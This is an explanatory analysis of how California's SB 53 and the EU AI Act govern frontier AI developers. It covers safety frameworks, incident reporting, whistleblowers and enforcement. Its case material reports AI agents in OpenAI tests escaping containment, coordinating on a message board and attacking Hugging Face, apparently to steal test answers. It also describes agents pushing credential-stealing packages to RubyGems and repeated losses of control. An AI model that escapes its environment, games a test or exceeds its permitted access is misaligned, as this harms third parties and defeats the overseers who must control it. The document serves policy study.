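SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including revenue from affiliated companies. A smaller company that trains such a model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

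Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased models, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set these thresholds itself. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A developer with a weak approach can therefore comply by describing it accurately and following it.

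The important change is that large developers must now comply with their own safety rules. If one released a model today that appeared to fail its own threshold, as xAI did in 2025, the attorney general could ask a court to decide whether the developer had broken its rule.

Developers can still change their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. A developer can therefore drop a rule just before acting against it and publish the justification almost a month later. It takes a legal risk only if it breaks the rule before dropping it.

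Other duties make it easier to check whether a developer follows its framework. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full information for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

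SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A watchdog group or an injured customer can report a suspected violation to the attorney general's office but cannot sue under the law. The law also gives nobody the power to stop a release.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office need only ask on its reporting form for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

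Large developers also send the Office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers submit both kinds of report confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although from January 2027 the Office must give the legislature anonymized information about incidents each year. The state therefore has a record that the developer cannot withdraw, but the public cannot check the company's statements against it.

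Because no inspector works inside the companies, the state depends heavily on employees to reveal what the companies don't disclose. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of SB 53 or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the whistleblower monthly. An employee who sues over a retaliatory dismissal, for example, needs to show only that the disclosure contributed to it. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

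These protections are strong but cover few people, because they apply only to employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains test environments and notices a gap in one might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report breaches of SB 53, but someone worried about a danger that breaks no law has much less protection.

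### Why developers write a separate document for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a legal compliance document alongside their better-known safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements.

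A company has a reason to keep its legal document separate from its statement of goals. It could be fined for breaking any commitment in the legal document, so its lawyers will want that document to be short and cautious. If the company had only one document, the lawyers might remove its more ambitious goals, and the public would lose a useful statement of what the company is trying to do.

But separating the two documents may also prevent the attorney general from enforcing the ambitious commitments. Suppose Anthropic had included its promise to pause in the Responsible Scaling Policy but not in the Frontier Compliance Framework. If it then failed to pause, it would argue that it had broken a voluntary policy, not the law.

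That argument might fail because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks," whatever the company calls them. A court could find that the voluntary policy counts too. The ban on misleading statements also applies regardless of which document they appear in. But a company with two documents can still dispute which one binds it.

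### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not yet published its separate governance document.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that this rating required special safeguards to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction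 with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

Midas interpreted the rule as depending only on the cyber rating, which OpenAI had already announced. OpenAI's interpretation made the case depend on the model's autonomy, which the company says it cannot yet measure definitively, so it used indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. OpenAI therefore both interpreted the rule and decided whether the model met the condition that its interpretation had added.

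Midas disputed both steps. It argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a previous, less advanced OpenAI model had topped rankings for completing tasks independently. Midas also said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

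A court would not have to accept OpenAI's reading. When a contract is ambiguous, judges often interpret it against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. But when a law imposes a penalty, judges tend to give the accused the benefit of the doubt, because people should be able to know in advance what it forbids. Both principles could apply here, since the company writes the framework and the state punishes breaches of it. SB 53 does not settle which should prevail. Its good-faith exception does not help OpenAI here, because it covers misleading statements rather than failure to follow the framework. Good faith might still reduce a fine.

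OpenAI's clarification creates its own problem. If the safety report changed what the framework required, OpenAI had arguably made a material change and had to publish a revised framework with a justification. Otherwise, the second condition must already have been in the framework, and OpenAI would have to show where.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Midas had no way to force one.

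In September Midas made a second complaint, which was easier to check. In its new governance framework, OpenAI had said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI's published reports on GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, but Midas says that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

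If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them privately, it still had to summarize the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. OpenAI might answer that the Preparedness assessments were enough. Its maximum penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. It could be $3 million if the court counted each of the three reports with missing tiers as a violation, or $12 million if it counted each of the twelve missing ratings.

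The two complaints suggest that the wording of a framework matters more under SB 53 than it did when frameworks were voluntary. A promise to publish a number between one and three leaves little room for dispute about whether the developer kept it. A legislature that wanted more such promises could require developers to write thresholds that an outsider can apply, or direct courts to interpret unclear thresholds against the developer.

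### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when a group of its agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

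On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing of state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, as Mission Local reported. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | What the attack involved | What was missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or taking them, which leads to death or injury | Unauthorized access to another company's systems | Nobody reported an injury or access to a frontier model's weights |
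| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by models that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control | Nobody reported an injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Agents that got round OpenAI's controls | Whether they deceived OpenAI, whether the exception for tests applies, and how much the catastrophic risk had grown |

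The second kind depends heavily on the scale of the damage. The attack matched two of the three types of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far below the $1 billion damage threshold. A fall in a company's share price would not have counted, because SB 53 excludes lost equity value.

The fourth kind is the only one that requires no injury or damage, and the state could have made a case for it. The law exempts behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but as KQED noted, nobody had told the models to leave the test environment or break into another company. However, an agent can get past a barrier without deceiving anyone. Whether catastrophic risk increased is also a matter of judgement, since there is no scale to measure it. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy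 committee, was less certain than Snow, saying it was unclear whether any incident in the past year had been reportable.

If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had until about 4 August to file its report, 15 days after it traced the attack to its own agents. In fact, it told the public on 21 July. SB 53 would not have made OpenAI disclose the attack any sooner, though the company would no longer have had a choice. (OpenAI also had separate reporting duties under European law.)

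A high reporting threshold spares the Office reports of minor faults, but it defeats part of the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks before legislators write stricter rules. Evidence from catastrophes comes too late to serve that purpose. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because these are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The Hugging Face attack was comparable to a near miss, and *Trust but Verify* accordingly recommends that the government receive enough information about serious incidents.

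In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it. In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would also let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The lower threshold alone would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was hurt. The bill's requirement that companies disclose loss-of-control incidents as such is more relevant to that attack.

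### From a letter to a subpoena

State attorneys general could act without SB 53. On 3 August, fifteen of them, all Republicans, wrote to Altman in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). California's attorney general, Bonta, a Democrat, was not among them. The fifteen said OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws on consumer protection and data privacy. They asked it to preserve eleven categories of documents and data, demanded that it not punish whistleblowers, and told it to stop the kind of test that had led to the attack until it could show it could run them responsibly.

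Without a court order, OpenAI could lawfully continue the tests. Stopping them might also have done harm, because a developer that does not test its models' hacking abilities may release one without knowing how dangerous it is. The request to keep documents had more force, because a company that destroys evidence after such a request can face penalties in a later lawsuit.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or answers, before filing a lawsuit. If a company refuses, he can ask a judge to order it to comply, and defying that order is contempt of court.

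The attorney general can use a subpoena to get facts that SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report. Under SB 53, the developer decides whether an incident meets the reporting threshold and, if it does, describes it briefly. With a subpoena, the attorney general chooses the questions and can ask about every incident, however small. But he has to know enough to ask, and the developer can object that a demand is too broad or covers privileged material, which takes time to resolve.

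In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so.

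The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed roughly a third of them.

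The two counts may not cover the same kind of event. Some of the undisclosed incidents could be trivial, such as an agent that opened a forbidden file and stopped. SB 53 required OpenAI to report only incidents that met its threshold, so the gap between the counts does not by itself show that OpenAI broke that law. But outsiders cannot judge how serious the incidents were without the details that the state says OpenAI is withholding.

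### The suit of 16 November

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public by claiming it kept the tests under strict control. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

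Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). Similar problems at other labs could help OpenAI argue that nobody in the industry yet knows how to prevent them, but they do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

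One of the state's claims rests on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To decide whether a practice is fraudulent, a court asks whether it was likely to deceive the public. Ambiguity is therefore less useful to OpenAI here than in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the company could say what it had meant by its own rule. In a deception case, the impression OpenAI gave readers matters more than what it meant.

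The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous, robust monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A voluntary document can become evidence of what a company told the public, even if a court would not treat it as the company's framework under SB 53.

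The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a factory that pollutes the air. Bonta argues that anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer is exposed to OpenAI's experiments. This claim does not require OpenAI to have promised anything.

Courts disagree about what nuisance law covers. A group of California cities and counties sued lead paint makers for nuisance and obtained a $305 million settlement. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid award against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to traditional nuisance cases in one respect, because OpenAI's own activity directly caused the intrusion. It is less clear that the public as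 a whole suffered.

### What the state could win

The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations and held both defendants liable for all of them, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

This count is hypothetical, because the complaint's figure of more than 80 counts incidents, and a court may not treat each one as a violation. A penalty of $400,000 would be less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, and trivial for a company that raised $122 billion in March.

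A court could also count violations in a way that produces a far larger sum, so the legal definition of a violation may matter more than the penalty set for each. In a case about misleading marketing for pelvic mesh implants, California's courts counted deceptive communications separately and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $302 million. If the judge in OpenAI's case counted each misleading statement, or each customer who saw one, the penalties could be substantial.

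The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. These might be many times larger than the penalties, but they would be difficult to calculate. The tests generated no revenue, so the state would have to show how much OpenAI earned indirectly, for example by bringing a model to market sooner because it had spent less on containment.

Court orders could matter most, because paying a fine does not make a company's next test safer. A judge could order OpenAI to keep its tests isolated, monitor them continuously and let an outside expert check that it does. If OpenAI disobeyed, it would risk contempt of court. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint notes that OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its most capable models, then ended the pause on 1 October. OpenAI was free to end that pause at any time, but it would need the court's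 permission to end one that a judge had ordered.

But judges are not experts in containing AI agents. An order to maintain "adequate" safeguards would recreate the argument over wording, and a detailed order might be out of date within months. The parties could write more workable terms in a settlement, which a judge can then enforce as an order.

### General law compared with a specific statute

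General laws such as the Unfair Competition Law cover harms that no legislator foresaw, such as hundreds of agents attacking a website to cheat on a test. These laws also have no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and they apply to companies too small for most of SB 53 to cover.

Nuisance law leaves developers less certain of their obligations than SB 53 does. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident, but nuisance law doesn't specify how isolated a test environment must be. The developer may learn that only when a judge rules on an attack in hindsight. It could lose despite having taken reasonable care, or reasonably hope to win after taking little.

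Enforcing general laws is also slow. Bonta sued four months after the attack, which is quick for a case of this kind, but the trial and appeals could take years. The lead-paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019. OpenAI announced at least two new generations of models between February and September 2026, so a final judgment might concern systems the company has already retired. A judge can issue a temporary order before the trial, but only if the state persuades the judge that it is likely to win or that waiting would do serious harm.

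A specific statute can work much faster when its trigger covers the case. Anyone can check whether OpenAI's reports contain risk tiers, and the duty to publish applies when the model comes out, before anyone has been hurt. But legislators have to choose the trigger in advance, often under pressure to make it narrow. Less than eight months after SB 53 took effect, the state's most serious known AI incident of 2026 fell outside the law's reporting rules, as state officials understood them.

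Neither law gives the public much control over whether the state acts. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. Others, including local prosecutors and people who have lost money, can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they rarely have the resources to investigate a company like OpenAI. Bonta acted on the Hugging Face attack, which was front-page news. But in February, his office would not say whether it was looking into the Midas Project's first complaint, which was about missing safeguards and came before anything had visibly gone wrong.

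The two kinds of law can support each other. SB 53 requires a company to write down its safety practices and keep redacted information for five years, and the state can use those documents in a deception case to show what the company said and knew. But the possibility of being sued over those documents also gives companies a reason to soften their wording. SB 53 would let a developer delete "continuous" and "robust" from its description of monitoring if it published a justification within 30 days.

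## The European AI Office's powers over model providers

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to inspect a model and to take it off the market. California's AI law gives nobody either power. The Commission exercises these powers mainly through a department called the AI Office. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. That was twelve days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

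### Duties under the Act and the Code of Practice

The Act calls these companies providers. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose unusual capabilities could seriously affect public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

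The provider of such a model must notify the Commission. Under Article 55, it must also test the model, including through adversarial testing. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

These duties are broad, and the Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, supplies the detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework, send it to the AI Office, and submit a report on each new model before releasing it in the EU.

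Signing the code is voluntary. A company can point to the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official European technical standard would. Under *Article 55*, a company that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

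As in California, the company writes its own framework and can weaken it. But a provider in Europe that does so, or even leaves the code, must still satisfy Article 55. The Commission can decide that the provider's remaining measures are inadequate, subject to review by the EU's courts.

### The power to demand documents

*Article 91* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess whether it complies. The Commission does not have to wait for an incident or suspect a breach. It must give the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. It can also make a request on behalf of a panel of scientific advisers, if the panel justifies its need for the information.

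The Commission used this power within a month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to Monday 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In an interview published two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, gives 29 August, but the interview had already appeared by then.

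The commentary also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies as recipients of requests about systemic risk. This seems to merge two sets of requests. According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, because they had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, and Virkkunen did not name them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had both broken into outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which describes the Euronews report, both companies had received requests after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

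In its security questions, the Commission asked how providers protect their models, including whether they run them in environments the models cannot break out of. It also asked how much access providers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the main concern was preventing people or an AI from stealing a model.

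According to Euractiv, if a provider ignores a request for information, the Commission sends a second one and can fine the provider if it ignores that too. The August letters are titled "Simple request for information", which suggests the same approach. Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not answer falsely, and the Commission can follow up with a binding decision. The AI Act does not distinguish between simple requests and binding decisions. It lists failure to comply with a request as grounds for a fine, so a provider that ignored even the first request would risk being fined.

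The Commission can also fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

### The power to test a model

If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* of the European Commission's text. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, without first asking for documents. The Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need its consent.

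The Commission can ask for access to a model through an API (the interface that lets other software use it) or by other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. It may appoint independent experts to do the work on its behalf. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor.

Testing a model may not reveal how the company handles it, so after an incident like the Hugging Face attack the AI Office would also need logs and internal messages, which it can request under Article 91. Before asking for access to the model, the Office can invite the company to a "structured dialogue" about its internal testing and safeguards, but the Act does not oblige the company to accept.

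### The power to withdraw a model

The strongest power is in *Article 93* of the European Commission's text, under which the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that does not comply can be fined, so in practice a request is close to an order.

The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal is more severe but has no separate condition. The Commission can request it "where necessary and appropriate", a phrase that also applies to the milder measures. This gives the Commission flexibility in an emergency, but a provider cannot tell in advance what would lead to a withdrawal and would probably argue about the wording in court. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have difficulty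 justifying a withdrawal if a smaller change would have solved the problem.

Withdrawing a model from the market would not have helped much with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never put on sale the prototype that was mainly responsible. The Commission could have threatened to withdraw OpenAI's other models, but it would have had to explain why taking a product away from European customers was a proportionate response to a failure in a test.

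Under Article 93, if a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer legally binding and close the matter. For example, OpenAI might offer to keep every hacking test disconnected from the internet. If that promise were only in its own safety framework, OpenAI could drop it, but it could not do so once the Commission had made the promise binding.

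### Fines and review by the courts

*Article 101* of the European Commission's text sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

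The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. In each case, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the code. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond.

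The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one.

For the other powers, a provider has the general right to ask the EU's courts to annul a decision that binds it. A letter that only invites an answer may not count as such a decision, so the provider might have to wait for a binding demand or a fine before suing. A decision to withdraw a model would count, but the withdrawal would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Providers also have procedural rights borrowed from an EU law on product safety, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. Under that law, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before it acts.

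### Whether the Hugging Face attack was a serious incident

The AI Office relies on providers to report serious incidents because it has no inspectors inside the companies. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm. Herbosch (2026) applies this definition to the attack in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

The first kind of harm is death or serious harm to someone's health, which nobody has reported. The second is serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which does not currently include Hugging Face. The third is a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Herbosch finds no public evidence of a serious enough breach, although the agents accessed five customer datasets. The argument for such a breach would be stronger if those datasets held personal data, because the EU treats data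 protection as a fundamental right.

That leaves serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" in this definition appears to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any. Read literally, the Act probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

The definition fits the attack badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that sorts job applications. They added the rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT and did not adapt the definition. In its guidelines, the Commission has tried to fill this gap by also treating "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents, and the code contains similar wording.

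The duty to report a breach "related to the model" may not cover a model's attack on someone else, since the phrase might mean only an attack on the model itself. The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, meaning that a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. Herbosch infers from this that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is sensible because the purpose of the duty is to tell the regulator about dangerous behaviour. However, neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

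OpenAI could also have argued that the Act did not cover the model. Its rules apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to others, but a prototype under test does not obviously qualify.

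Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from the "development" of a model, which would make little sense if their duties began only at release. Some lawyers therefore think that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start, and that only enforcement has to wait. This does not settle the case of a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. A model only has to contribute to an incident indirectly to trigger the duty to report it, so Sol's involvement could have been enough, and a useful report would then have had to mention the prototype too.

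OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so it would have had until about 25 July. California's rules would have given it ten more days. It would also have had to send the AI Office an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

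According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively and complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. OpenAI may still have met the code's deadline, since it could have published its post on 21 July and filed its report four days later. A regulator that learns of an attack after the public does can still investigate, but it can no longer help warn other possible targets before the news is out.

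OpenAI's silence about other incidents is more worrying. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, according to Herbosch. Independent researchers disclosed this in September. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. It also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as a message board.

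Perhaps neither incident met the threshold. But the provider makes that judgement first, and the AI Office cannot easily question that judgement if it does not know about the incident.

### Thirty-six people and several ways to complain

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a figure of 40 for everyone in the Office who works on AI safety. Both figures are small, and the difference between them probably reflects who is counted.

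Suppose a thorough evaluation takes six people three months. If all 36 did nothing else, they could finish 24 evaluations a year. But they also have to read providers' safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, and the answers to the August requests. If this reading took two-thirds of their time, they could finish eight. That might be enough to examine each leading developer once a year, but not every model it releases.

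The Commission can call on outside experts. It appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, as the Commission's *AI scientific panel* records. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Most of the panel's members are academics with other work to do, so they are better placed to identify a risk than to spend months going through a company's logs.

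Complaints can save the Office some of that searching. Mätzler and 高 describe three channels. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can report, for example, that its provider has not given them adequate documentation. People who work with a provider can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

The RubyGems case shows why such channels are useful. OpenAI had filed no report, but outside researchers had found the evidence, and a public complaint tool gives such researchers somewhere to send it. An employee could supply something more valuable, such as the name of an internal document, which the Commission can then demand under Article 91.

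A complaint does not oblige the Commission to open an investigation, and the same small team has to sort the serious complaints from the rest. Most of the leading developers' staff work in the United States, where European law may not protect whistleblowers who are dismissed for contacting the Commission.

### What providers object to

To meet the code's reporting requirements, a provider must keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, investigate the causes of each serious incident and keep the records for at least five years. Act legal, a law firm, expects this to require significant effort and cultural change, although it thinks companies will also detect risks earlier. The code limits the burden by requiring the first report to contain only what the provider knows at the time, basing the level of detail on the severity of the incident and letting providers group similar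 incidents together. The cost is probably not a serious obstacle for companies that spend billions of dollars on training models, but it could be a greater burden for a smaller provider.

A reasonable objection to the AI Office's powers is that they put confidential information at risk. The Office may ask for source code, security plans and descriptions of unfixed vulnerabilities, all of which would be valuable to a competitor or a hostile state. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, and members of the scientific panel have signed declarations of confidentiality. These rules make it possible to punish a leak but not to reverse it. The Commission can reduce the risk by testing a model through an API, so that the weights never leave the company, and by asking only for documents it has the staff to read.

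The objection about legal uncertainty is the strongest, and it applies to the incidents that matter most. If lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a prototype in a test environment, a provider can hardly know whether it must report an escape. Virkkunen considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That is the Commission's position, but only a court can settle the question, and only after a provider challenges a Commission decision.

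Herbosch suggests that the Commission clarify its guidelines to cover attacks by models, and near misses that reveal a much greater risk. Incidents involving only unreleased models are harder to cover, because guidelines cannot extend the Act beyond what legislators wrote. For those, Herbosch considers a "safe harbour", an arrangement used in aviation to protect people from sanctions when they report an incident. The code already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A safe harbour would probably produce more reports, but it would also let a careless company escape a fine by reporting promptly.

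### Whether the powers have changed what companies do

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any model evaluation, withdrawal or fine under these powers. It had used only the power to demand information. The investigation that Euronews reported had not led to any published preliminary findings, which the Commission must send to a company before fining it.

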